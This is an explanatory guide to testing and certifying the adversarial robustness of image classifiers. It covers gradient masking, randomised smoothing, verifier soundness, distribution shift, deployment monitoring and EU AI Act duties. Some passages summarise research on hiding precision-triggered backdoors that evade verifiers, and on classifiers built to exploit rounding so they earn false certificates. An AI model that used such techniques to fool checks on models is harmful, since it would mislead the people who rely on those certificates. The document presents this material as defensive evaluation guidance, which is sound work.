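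With about 490 queries per image and access to the class probabilities, the method fooled two undefended ImageNet networks on all 100 test images, while Square Attack succeeded on 98% for one network and 26% for the other. But the average l-infinity change was 31/255 on the first network and 37/255 on the second, compared with the usual limit of 4/255. The second figure is larger than the stated search radius, which the paper does not explain. The method may become useful for testing defended systems, but these results don't show that yet.

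### Signs of gradient masking

Comparing the results of these attacks can reveal that some of them failed for technical reasons. Athalye and colleagues list five signs:

| Sign | Why it should not happen | What it probably means |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | The longer attack can do everything the shorter one can | The longer attack is stuck in a local optimum |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | The white-box attacker knows strictly more | The gradients are missing or misleading |
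| Unlimited changes do not reach 100% success | The attacker could swap in a picture of something else | The attack is broken |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss | A directed search should beat guessing | The gradients are worse than no information |
| A larger limit does not raise success | The larger ball contains the smaller one | The attack cannot use the extra room |

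Two of the defences above show the second sign. Thermometer encoding kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% under a transfer attack, and Square Attack was the strongest component against Xiao's network.

The third sign is easy to test. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an l-infinity limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey square. If there are ten equally common labels, no classifier can then get more than about 10% right, so higher accuracy means the attack has failed.

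The absence of all five signs does not prove that a test is sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that some masked defences, particularly those that inject noise, do not show the signs, and that researchers had begun to treat the list as a conclusive test.

### How attacks and certificates check each other

A certificate limits how much further a stronger attack could lower a network's measured accuracy. One handwritten-digit network in Croce and Hein's comparison had a reported accuracy of 96.38% under attack at an l-infinity limit of 0.3, and a verifier had proved that its accuracy at that limit was at least 93.32%. The three-point gap could have come from loose bounds or weak attacks. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy under attack to 93.96%, so most of the gap came from weak attacks, and no future attack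 within the same limit can lower it by more than another 0.64 points.

When the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is wide, the team should focus its remaining effort on the undecided images, which have been neither certified nor broken, using a longer attack and a certifier that uses more compute. If the attack breaks many more of these images, the earlier attacks were weak, and if the certifier proves many more of them robust, the earlier bounds were loose.

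A successful attack inside a certified ball suggests a fault in the certificate. Once the team has ruled out a mismatched norm or pixel scale and an unlucky noise sample, either the code has a bug or the combination is unsound, as with cascades.

Ordinary attacks may miss faults in a verifier, so researchers have built tests for verifiers. *SoundnessBench* (2024) contains 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples that are hard for attacks to find, and it exposed bugs in three verifiers, including the leading one, α,β-CROWN. In the version used for *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every problem has a counterexample, so a verifier that reports "proved" probably has a bug. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) added a residual network to the benchmark.

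### Errors in the certificate

Proofs of robustness assume exact real numbers, but computers round. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) looked for adversarial examples just inside the certified radius, sometimes by a margin in the 13th decimal place, where PGD would never find them. They succeeded on up to 15% of images for a network trained on handwritten digits, and on more than half of inputs for random linear classifiers. When they also allowed for rounding in the measured distance, the success rates were lower but still above zero. Interval arithmetic that always rounds outwards is a sound remedy. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius is not, because the error depends on the model and the data.

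Randomised smoothing can fail much worse if someone designs the classifier to exploit rounding errors. Voracek and Hein built one that returns label 1 when (*x* − *a*) + *a* equals *x* in computer arithmetic, with *a* = 210/255. If *x* is *a* plus noise, the two are almost always equal. If *x* is 0 plus noise, they are equal only 46% of the time. Smoothing therefore certified label 1 within 1.26 of *a*, even though 0 is only 0.82 away and has a different label. A version for images had 100% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images sorted into two classes, yet every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. Their corrected procedure changes little for ordinary networks, so the main danger is a dishonest supplier, and a buyer can insist on the correction.

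The deployed network may also differ from the one that the verifier analysed. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0, but in double precision it equals 1, and changing the order of additions can also change the result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid backdoors in a network and used such differences to trigger them. One version had 98.11% accuracy in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another version's accuracy switched between the same two figures when the batch size on a graphics processor changed from ten to one. Every verifier they tested missed at least two of their four types of backdoor. A team that uses someone else's network should therefore run its attacks on the deployed hardware, with the deployed precision and batch size.

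With too few samples, treating the observed vote share as the true probability can overstate the certified radius. Suppose 99 of 100 noisy copies get the right label at σ = 0.25. Using 0.99 as the true probability gives a radius of 0.58, but the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is only 0.911, which gives 0.34. A classifier with a true probability of 0.95 gets at least 99 correct votes about 4% of the time, and its true radius is only 0.41.

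If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being false, a test on 10,000 images may include about ten false ones. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* calls its accuracy figures "approximate" for this reason and finds the difference negligible. That is reasonable for a percentage, but a claim that every certificate on a list is valid needs a stricter limit. To support that claim for 1,000 images at 99.9% confidence, each certificate can have an error probability of at most one in a million. With 100,000 copies at σ = 0.25, this reduces the largest possible radius only slightly, from 0.95 to 0.91.

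### Audits with planted canaries

All these tests measure performance on given images. Jung and Szyller propose adding deliberately difficult ones, called canaries, to the training data:

1. Choose about 1% of the training images, preferring those that a reference model places near a decision boundary.
2. Replace each one's label with the most plausible wrong label.
3. Train the defended model as usual, and keep the canaries for which it has learned the wrong label.
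4. Search for the smallest change that makes the model return the original label.

The tests of the combined defence used three kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives misclassified images more weight. The last column of the table is the product of the two columns before it.

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary attack success | Canaries learned | Learned canaries recovered | Recovered, of all canaries |
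|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.3% | 36.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% | 61.4% |
| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 80.6% | 88.6% | 71.4% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% | 63.0% |

Jung and Szyller conclude that the audit reveals failures and differences that the usual figures do not show. The recovery rates are high, but an attack on a canary pushes the model towards the correct label, which the rest of the training data supports. That should be easier than pushing it away from a correct answer. The difference between standard training and TRADES also nearly disappears when one counts all the canaries, so it may only reflect which canaries each model learned.

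The audit is more convincing as a test of certificates. With randomised smoothing, the certifier gave the fragile canary images small radii, as it should, with a mean of 0.061 compared with 0.449 for ordinary images. No attack succeeded inside a certified radius. Because the audit requires training a model on wrong labels, it tests the training method rather than the model the team will release.

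### From raw counts to a claim

Suppose the marketplace tests its smoothed pipeline on 1,000 weapon photos at an l2 radius of 0.5. A photo counts as handled correctly if the system refuses it or sends it to staff.

| Test | Photos that got through | Of these, new | Still handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 40 | 40 | 960 |
| AutoAttack, version for randomised defences | 70 | 70 | 890 |
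| Adaptive attack | 95 | 45 | 845 |
| Decision-based attack | 40 | 5 | 840 |
| Longer adaptive attack on the 280 undecided photos | 10 | 10 | 830 |

The attack rows leave out the 40 photos that got through unaltered. The adaptive attack alone would have given 86.5%. Counting the best attack on each photo, as Athalye and colleagues recommend, gives 83.0%.

The certifier proves that 560 photos stay refused within the radius, and no attack succeeds on any of them. Each of the 1,000 tests has a 0.1% chance of producing a false certificate, so the team can be 99.9% confident that at most five certificates are false, and it reports 555. The longer attack breaks only 10 of the 280 undecided photos, which suggests that loose bounds cause most of the remaining gap.

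The team subtracts 1.645 standard errors from each figure to get a 95% lower confidence bound for future photos of the same kind. The bounds are 81.0% under attack and 52.9% certified, just above the required 80% and 50%.

Abstentions need their own count. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* points out that an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can still make the vote so close that the system abstains. Suppose that happened with 140 of the 830 photos. The claim would then read:

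On 1,000 held-out weapon photos, the deployed pipeline refused or referred to staff 96.0% of the photos without an attack. This fell to 83.0% under the strongest of four attacks on each photo, at l2 radius 0.5. The attacker knew everything except the random noise. Attacks forced a referral for 14.0% of photos. The pipeline provably refused at least 55.5% of photos at the same radius, with 99.9% confidence for the total. Results for other norms, rotations, lighting changes and stickers are reported separately.

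## How far benchmark results carry over to real use

The marketplace based its claim on its own photos, but many teams have only a published result on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and want to know how far it applies to their system. The real system may differ from the benchmark in its images, the changes made to them, the size of the task and how attackers behave. A team should measure these gaps separately, because fixing one often does little to fix the others.

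### New images

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 robust models on images unlike their training data. For CIFAR-10, they used four collections of photographs or artwork from other sources, plus 15 artificial corruptions, such as fog, blur and JPEG compression, at five severities each. This required 80 attack runs per model, so they replaced AutoAttack with a similar attack that is about 32 times faster. They also ran six unfamiliar attacks on the original test images.

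The table shows the average fall in accuracy under attack, in percentage points. The ceilings are Li and colleagues' estimates for a model with perfect robustness on the benchmark.

| Training set and limit | Fall, new images | Ceiling, new images | Fall, new attacks | Ceiling, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 18 | 66% | 18 | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 71% | 42 | 35% |
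| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 27 | 43% | 22 | 52% |

The top CIFAR-10 model in the l-infinity setting fell from 70.7% on the benchmark to 44.4% on new images. Some shifts did far more damage than average, with falls of 30 points under fog and 32 under changed contrast.

The benchmark is still useful for choosing between models. For most kinds of new image, accuracy under attack rises almost linearly with the benchmark score. Li and colleagues extended these lines to get the ceilings, which therefore hold only if future models follow the same trend. The slope can be very shallow. For fog on ImageNet it is about 0.1, so ten extra points on the benchmark bring about one extra point in fog.

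The best models lose the most points on new images, which Li and colleagues interpret as diminishing returns. But the top model kept 63% of its robustness, while one ranked 111th kept 58%, so the top model was still the better choice. There are exceptions, such as a network that lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average of 9, and fell from 22nd place to 57th overall.

A certificate remains valid on a new image because the proof makes no assumption about where the image came from. However, the certified radius may shrink, and the certified label may be wrong. In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) measured the average certified radius of smoothed CIFAR-10 models, counting misclassified images as zero. It fell by up to 56% on corrupted images. The models performed worst on fog, frost, snow, brightness and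 contrast corruptions, which change large areas of an image smoothly. Other models stayed accurate on the same images, so the images could still be classified correctly.

Training on Gaussian noise probably teaches a network to ignore fine-grained changes but not smooth ones. Sun and colleagues tested this by adding single-frequency wave patterns, each with an l2 norm of 4, to the test images. For low- and middle-frequency patterns, the average certified radius was always below 0.3.

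To measure this gap, a team can label about 400 recent images from each camera or source and run the benchmark's attack and certifier on them. The standard error is then at most 2.5 points, which is small enough to detect an 18-point fall. The wave-pattern test can show in advance which kinds of weather or lighting will shrink the certificates.

Li and colleagues found that, for the two shifts they tried, the rate at which two robust models agree on attacked new images is also a linear function of the rate at which they agree on attacked old ones. If labels are too expensive to collect, a team can therefore attack several models on both the benchmark images and its own, fit a line to the agreement rates, and use that line to convert benchmark robustness into an estimate for its own images.

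### New kinds of change

Robustness in one norm carries over fairly well to other norms and larger limits, but much less to changes that no norm ball describes well. Li and colleagues used four such attacks: one shifts colours, one bends the image slightly, and two search within a limit on how different the image looks, as measured by a neural network. Benchmark robustness predicted resistance to the colour attack well, but for CIFAR-10 models trained in l-infinity it had almost no correlation with resistance to bending.

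Part of the 42-point fall for l2 models in the table above comes from attacks that made larger changes than the training limit allowed. One of the unfamiliar attacks was an l-infinity attack of 8/255, which can have an l2 length of 1.74, more than three times the limit used in training. Another doubled the l2 limit.

These are results for four CIFAR-10 models:

| Training | Clean | Under attack, l-infinity 8/255 | New images, no attack | Attacks in other norms or at larger limits | Attacks outside any norm ball |
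|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 83.4% | 49.4% | 64.6% | 45.5% | 19.1% |
| The same with VR | 72.9% | 48.9% | 56.4% | 43.3% | 24.8% |
| Perceptual attacks with VR | 72.5% | 29.4% | 56.8% | 33.6% | 55.0% |
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 1.0% | 83.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Variation regularisation (VR) is a training penalty meant to help against unforeseen attacks. The 55.0% result is less impressive than it looks, because that model trained on the same type of perceptual attack as two of the four in the test, and it lost 20 points on the standard benchmark.

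CARD-Deck, which led RobustBench's ranking for natural corruptions, handles new images far better than the adversarially trained models but has almost no resistance to an attacker. Adversarial training, in turn, made accuracy much worse in Croce and colleagues' fog test. A camera system that has to cope with both weather and attackers therefore needs a separate test for each.

The adaptive mixture by Bai and colleagues, which sets the weight on its robust model for each input, had the best average over new images and new attacks. It kept 46.7% under the unfamiliar attacks, compared with 35.8% for the benchmark's leading model, though these attacks were general rather than adaptive.

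Certificates can cover some realistic changes. *GSmooth* (2022) extends randomised smoothing to transformations such as rotational and zoom blur. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) learns a perturbation set from examples of altered images, then uses smoothing to certify against it. Its guarantee depends on how well the learned set matches the changes that occur in use.

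A team can measure this gap by testing its system on each kind of change it will meet, at several strengths. Testing at one strength is not enough because, as *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) warns, one model's advantage over another may disappear when a shift becomes slightly stronger. The team should also search for the worst setting for each image. *GSmooth* had higher accuracy on random corruptions than under adaptive attack, so an average over random settings would have overstated its robustness. Blur, rotation and compression each have only one or two parameters, so a program can try the full range of settings in small steps.

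### Larger images and harder tasks

CIFAR-10 images are tiny and fall into ten categories. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) surveys the larger models that now find objects, outline them pixel by pixel or answer questions about a picture. Cullen and colleagues note that certification research has mostly concerned classifiers and has only recently extended to other outputs, such as numerical predictions.

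Image size alone weakens an l2 certificate. A colour frame of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels has about 6.3 million values, so an l2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an l-infinity radius of only 0.05/255, a twentieth of one brightness step.

A benchmark may also measure success per object when the deployed system needs it per frame. Suppose a detector keeps each object under attack with a probability of 95%. If a frame contains 20 objects and the failures are independent, the detector keeps all of them in only 36% of frames. The 95% figure, though accurate per object, would be misleading for a system that must not miss anything. However, a benchmark with many categories can understate robustness in use, because an ImageNet attack succeeds even if it only turns one breed of dog into another, an error that would not matter to the marketplace.

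Large models that use the same public component share some of its weaknesses. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack in which Zhao and colleagues used CLIP, a public model that matches images with text, to alter images. The altered images made other, larger vision-language models give the attacker's chosen response at a high rate.

To measure the effect of scale, the team should attack the full task at full resolution and count only the errors that matter, per object and per frame. Repeating the test on reduced images shows how much of the change comes from size. If the system contains a public component, the team should also compute transfer attacks on that component alone.

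### What real attackers do

A norm ball is a good model of an attacker who looks for a nearly invisible change, but there is little evidence that real attackers work this way. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched a public database of more than 1,600 AI failure reports and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

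Apruzzese and colleagues then examined the logs of a commercial detector that uses image classifiers to recognise phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. They looked through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. On those 100 pages the attackers had restyled the company's name (25 pages), blurred its logo (23), cropped images (20) or left the name out (16), none of which requires a gradient.

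Apruzzese and colleagues are confident in this result but say they cannot prove it. Their sample also leaves out any page that the detector confidently misclassified, because it included only cases the detector was uncertain about. Still, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detection, and describes most defences against gradient attacks in that field as requiring a lot of resources for what they achieve.

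Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn the question into a calculation. Let *A* be the accuracy of an ordinary model, *z* the accuracy lost through robust training, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs *c*ₙ and a successful attack costs *c*ₐ. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust one errs on attacks no more often than on other inputs. The two models then cost the same when

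$$c_a\,p\,(A-z)=c_n\,(1-p)\,z .$$

The left side is the saving on attacks, and the right side is the cost of extra ordinary errors. The simplified equation in the paper omits a factor of *z*. If the two costs are equal, *A* is 95% and *p* is 1%, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate. Few robust models come that close to the accuracy of their ordinary counterparts.

The answer can reverse if a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary error. If robust training loses five points of accuracy and one input in 1,000 is an attack, the robust model is worth having once a successful attack does about 56 times as much harm as an ordinary error. If the model stops only 70% of attacks, which is nearer the published results, the threshold is 71 times. Accepting a weapon photo might well do that much more harm than wrongly refusing a picture of a kitchen knife.

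Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should first try other controls, such as identity checks, frequent retraining and human-written rules. They make exceptions for models that thieves have already copied and for models shipped to users, who can take them apart. Researchers took apart the antivirus product Cylance and added strings from its list of trusted software to malicious files. Cylance then accepted the files as harmless.

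The main reply to Apruzzese and colleagues is that attackers use simple tricks because they still work. Once a defender blocks blurred logos, the attacker will try something else, and past attacks are a poor guide to what that will be. Attackers can also search for adversarial inputs without gradients, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out. There is therefore good reason to do worst-case testing wherever attackers can try repeatedly and profit from success. There is much less reason to test only within a norm ball, since cropping and heavy blurring lie far outside the usual limits. The marketplace should therefore also search for the worst crop, blur or sticker.

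Random audits can set an upper limit on *p*. If experts check 1,000 randomly chosen inputs and find no attack, *p* is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. A team can estimate the effort an attack takes by paying outsiders to attempt one, and it should record their hours as well as their queries. In a phishing competition that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, the winning team of two used 320 queries and took 42 days, while the third-placed entrant, working alone, used 608 queries and took 12 days.

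### Correct on most perturbations

If few attackers look for the single worst change, a team might settle for a model that is right on nearly all changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* proposes this as a balance between average and worst-case performance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define the probabilistic robustness of an input *x* with label *y* as

$$\mathrm{PR}(x)=\Pr_{\delta\sim D}\big[F(x+\delta)=y\big],$$

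where *D* is a stated distribution of changes within a given radius. One way to train for it is to minimise the average loss over the worst few per cent of random changes, in place of the loss on the single worst one.

Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods across 229 models and seven datasets. In most cases, adversarial training gave better probabilistic robustness than the methods designed for it, as well as better resistance to attacks. The specialised methods kept more clean accuracy and overfitted less. A team that already uses adversarial training therefore has little reason to switch unless clean accuracy is its main concern. (Work on such methods continues, for example in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026).)

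High probabilistic robustness does not rule out a successful attack, because attackers do not choose changes at random. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image lies at an l2 distance of 0.1 from a flat decision boundary. A random change of length 0.5 spreads over 3,072 values, so its component towards the boundary has a standard deviation of only 0.5/√3072, or about 0.009. To cross the boundary, that component would have to be 11 standard deviations above its mean, which has a probability below 10⁻²⁷. The image is therefore almost perfectly robust to random changes of this size, yet an attacker who follows the gradient can cross the boundary with a change of just over 0.1.

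Even an attacker who guesses blindly may eventually succeed by uploading many variants.

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the majority vote. A high share of correct copies therefore guarantees that no change within the certified radius can alter the result. The same share measured on a classifier that doesn't use the vote does not show that it can withstand an attacker.

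Probabilistic robustness is a sensible requirement for sensor noise, vibration and other disturbances that nobody controls. The team has to choose the distribution *D* to match these disturbances, preferably from recorded data, and draw enough samples from it. It takes about 30,000 draws without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one change in 10,000 causes an error on a given image.

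## Running the defence and documenting it for release

The tests described so far can take days, but a running system has to answer each input before a deadline. Its operators need to know what a certificate means, and its engineers which changes to the model invalidate it.

### Working within a time budget

A camera that records 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each frame. If one pass through the network takes one millisecond, certifying a frame with 100,000 noisy copies takes 100 seconds, during which 3,000 more frames arrive. The table compares the alternatives for smoothing at σ = 0.25, assuming there is time for 30 passes per frame, and for single-pass certificates.

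| Method | Time per frame | Guarantee for that frame |
|---|---|---|
| Full certification | 100 s | Radius up to 0.95, at 99.9% confidence |
| Certify a test set offline, predict live with 30 copies | 30 ms | The smoothed classifier's answer or an abstention, at 99.9% confidence; no radius |
| Certify live with 30 copies | 30 ms | Radius up to 0.21, at 99.9% confidence |
| Spread 100,000 copies over 3,000 processors | 33 ms | Same as full certification |
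| Sample in stages | 1.8 s on average, at best | A preset radius or nothing |
| Certify selected frames only | 100 s for each one selected | Full for those frames, none for the rest |
| Lipschitz network | 1 ms | Proof, usually in l2 |
| IBP | About 2 ms | Proof, usually in l-infinity |

Certifying offline and predicting live is the usual choice for a large network. With 30 noisy copies and an allowed error of 0.1%, the leading label must beat the runner-up by at least 25 votes to 5. If the network labels 95% of noisy copies correctly, the system almost always answers. At 80%, it abstains more than half the time, although with 1,000 copies it would almost always answer. The offline test shows what share of similar frames has a certificate, but not whether the current frame does.

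An error limit that looks strict for one image may be too loose for a video. At 108,000 frames an hour, a 0.1% limit allows up to 108 wrong labels an hour if every vote is nearly tied. Cutting the limit to 0.001% reduces that to about one, but raises the required vote to 27 against 3.

The same 30 copies can also give a small certificate. The engineer has to choose the candidate label before drawing them, and can use the previous frame's label because it doesn't depend on the new noise. The certified radius is 0.21 if all 30 copies receive the candidate label and 0.15 if one does not.

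Batching leaves the guarantee unchanged, and Cullen and colleagues note that each graphics processor needs only enough memory for the model. This may suit a data centre, but few cameras could carry the hardware. Cullen and colleagues also note that papers rarely compare the resources that different certificates need, so a team has to time the candidate certificates on its own machines.

Staged sampling reduces the average time but not the worst case. Horváth and colleagues found it to be up to 55 times faster for a preset radius, but an attacker can submit images with close votes, which always reach the last stage. NIST lists energy-latency attacks, which make a model use more time or power, among those that need only query access. The system therefore needs a fixed cut-off, after which it treats the input as uncertified.

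Certifying only selected inputs suits the marketplace better than a camera. One processor could fully certify 864 photos a day, perhaps those in the "tools" category. But the seller chooses the category, so they could list a weapon under "toys" to avoid the check. The rule that selects the inputs has to use something the attacker cannot control, or have its own proof of robustness.

Of the options here, only a single-pass certificate gives every frame a proof without sampling error. Its disadvantages are the lower clean accuracy described earlier and, for Lipschitz networks, radii that Cullen and colleagues say are often smaller than those from smoothing.

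### What an operator can conclude from a certificate

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct or that the input is clean. Cullen and colleagues point out that, for an attacked image, the smallest change that alters the label may even restore the correct one.

An attacked image can also have a larger certified radius than the original. A photo of a weapon might lie 0.3 from a flat decision boundary. If an attacker moves it 0.9 straight across the boundary, it ends up 0.6 inside the region for harmless objects. The system can then certify "harmless" with a radius of up to 0.6, twice the largest radius it could have given the original. An operator who trusted photos with large radii would trust the attacked photo more than the original.

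Attacked images may tend to have small certified radii, because many attacks stop just past the decision boundary. Cullen and colleagues call this a heuristic with no theory behind it. In their view, an operator can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate. A certificate would be more informative if the attacker had to stay within the radius, but a website's operator never sees the original image and so cannot enforce that limit.

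Some researchers argue that certificates may make a system less secure, because published radii help attackers. If a system returns a radius of 0.4, the attacker knows that smaller changes won't alter the prediction and can skip them. The attacker can then try a larger change and read the new radius. If the radius falls, the boundary is probably closer, so even an attacker without access to gradients has a direction to follow.

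Certified radii can help an attacker, but the system can keep them in an internal log, hidden from everyone except an attacker who has the model and can compute them anyway. With staged sampling, response times also leak information, because a quick answer shows that the vote was clear. The system should therefore return every answer after the same delay.

Cullen and colleagues argue more broadly that certificates may provide "security theater", an appearance of protection that leads people to neglect other measures because they believe they have a guarantee. They compare this with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what a system reveals about any one person, where critics feared that guarantees could become advertising.

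A partial guarantee still narrows the attacker's options. No new technique for making small changes to a picture can overturn the marketplace's certified refusals, though a seller who is free to crop or blur the picture may get around them. The guarantee is therefore worth most where small changes are the easiest attack. Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee helps, but expect the way people present certificates to undo the benefit. A simple remedy is to show operators "stable within 0.5" and never "verified" or "safe".

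### Abstention

If a missing certificate is the most useful signal, the system can abstain whenever the certified radius is below a threshold τ. The system then gives the same answer to any two inputs within τ of each other, unless it abstains on at least one.

Abstaining when the certified radius is below a threshold τ makes wrong answers harder to cause and abstentions easier. If an image is classified correctly with certified radius *R*, an attacker must change it by at least *R* + τ to get a wrong answer accepted, because the changed image needs its own certified ball of radius τ, and balls with different labels cannot overlap. In a Lipschitz network, forcing an abstention can take a change of only *R* − τ. With *R* = 0.6 and τ = 0.25, a wrong answer takes a change of at least 0.85, rather than the 0.6 needed without the threshold, but an abstention may take only 0.35.

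Engineers usually have to set τ according to how many inputs the fallback can handle. Suppose the marketplace receives 10,000 photos a day and its staff can review 500 of them, or 5%. If τ is the radius that 5% of honest photos fall below, honest sellers already use all the review capacity. The attacker in the threat model has ten accounts with 50 uploads each, so they could add another 500 photos and double the queue.

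The harm from forced abstentions depends on the fallback. If the website accepts photos whenever the review queue is full, an attacker can sell weapons by forcing enough abstentions to fill it. Holding the listings is safer, but it lets an attacker delay honest sellers. Limiting reviews per account would help, for example by moving an account to the back of the queue after five abstentions in a day.

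A machine that cannot wait for a person needs a safe action, such as slowing down or stopping. It could also switch to a second model, but the answer has a guarantee only if both that model and the switch have certificates.

The record should include accuracy on the inputs the system answers, accuracy on all inputs counting abstentions as errors, and the abstention rate under attack. For example, a system that answers 60 of 100 images and gets 57 right is 95% accurate on the images it answers and 57% accurate overall.

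### Monitoring

A sudden rise in abstentions is easy to detect. With 10,000 independent uploads a day and a normal abstention rate of 5%, the daily count has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 22. A day with more than 565 abstentions would be over three standard deviations above the mean. The cause could be an attack, but it could also be a new phone camera or a fault in the software.

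The system may answer a successful attack confidently, which makes the attack harder to find. A separate detector is unlikely to solve this. NIST reports that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that recent work found detection as difficult as building a defence. The marketplace should instead have staff check a random sample of accepted photos, including photos with large radii. It should also log long runs of nearly identical uploads, which may come from someone searching for the boundary.

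These checks matter more if the marketplace retrains on photos that its system accepted, because an undetected weapon photo would enter the training data labelled "harmless".

### Re-certification after a change

A certificate applies to one exact function, so retraining invalidates every certificate, even if clean accuracy stays the same. The team has to certify the test set again and repeat the adaptive attack on the new model. Reusing the adversarial images that fooled the old model is only a transfer attack, which is a weak test. At 100 seconds per photo, certifying 1,000 photos takes 28 hours on one processor. Staged sampling could cut this to about half an hour if the team needs only one preset radius.

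Compressing a network, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits, may not require repeating the full certification. If the compressed network disagrees with the original on at most a share *q* of noisy copies of an image, the probability of the top label falls by at most *q*. An engineer can run both networks on 342 fresh noisy copies of a certified image. If they never disagree, *q* is below 2% with 99.9% confidence. A lower limit of 0.95 on the top label's probability then becomes 0.93, and at σ = 0.25 the certified radius falls from 0.41 to 0.37. The combined confidence is 99.8%, and the check takes 684 passes instead of 100,000.

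Compressing a Lipschitz network by rounding its weights can push each layer's constant slightly above 1. If 20 layers each have a constant of 1.01, the product is 1.22, which cuts every certified radius by 18%. Rounding the values that pass between layers also creates small jumps. No Lipschitz constant covers a jump, so the engineer needs a separate bound on their effect.

Changing the preprocessing can change what the certified radius means, even if the network stays the same. If a new step doubles the contrast before the image reaches the certified network, a radius of 0.5 at the network covers changes of only 0.25 in the upload. With smoothing, the engineer can avoid this by adding the noise to the decoded upload and running all the preprocessing afterwards. The preprocessing is then part of the base classifier, so the radius always refers to the upload, although changing the preprocessing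 still requires new votes.

### The release record

The record should let someone outside the team repeat the tests and recognise when they no longer apply. It should state:

- **The system:** versions of the weights, preprocessing and code, with the numerical precision, batch size and hardware.
- **The threat model:** the completed threat-model template, with the norm and pixel scale of each perturbation set.
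- **The certificate:** the method, noise level, number of copies, confidence and certified accuracy at each radius, and whether live inputs get a certificate or only the test set did.
- **The attacks:** each attack and its settings, with accuracy under the strongest attack on each image.
- **Operation:** the threshold, abstention rates with and without an attack, the fallback, the response time and who may see the radii.
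- **Expiry:** the changes that require new tests, and the name of the person who decides.

The record also has to state which attacks the defence does not cover. The six attacker capabilities in NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) make a good checklist:

| Capability | What it allows | Does the combined defence cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Control of inputs at run time | Evasion | Within the stated limits |
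| Query access | Black-box evasion, energy-latency attacks, many privacy attacks | Evasion only |
| Control of training data | Poisoning, including hidden triggers | No |
| Control of the labels of training data | Stronger poisoning | No |
| Control of the model | Hidden triggers, malicious updates | No |
| Control of source code | Altered libraries or random number generator | No |

Control of source code is particularly important for smoothing. The certificate is valid only if attackers cannot choose the noise, and an attacker who can alter or predict the random numbers can choose it.

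### What the general rules require

The NIST catalogue is non-binding guidance. It lists adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the three classes of defence that have proved resilient to evasion, and notes that all of them reduce accuracy and require more computation.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will be binding on providers of high-risk systems. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must:

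- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle;
- come with instructions that declare their accuracy and the metrics used;
- be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for which backup or fail-safe plans are one method;
- resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities, with measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control adversarial examples.

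Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no norm, radius or minimum score. It requires providers to declare accuracy but does not specify whether that includes accuracy under attack, so a provider could arguably publish only its accuracy on clean inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and aims to inform the standards and measurement methods that will supply the detail.

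These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because standards and national authorities were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A team that plans to replace a model or add a certified component after the relevant date should therefore first check whether the change would end the exemption.

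The amendments also link Article 15 to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. A high-risk system that meets that law's conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but the robustness and accuracy parts still require separate evidence. By 2 September 2027, the Commission must publish guidance on monitoring systems after sale, with a voluntary template.

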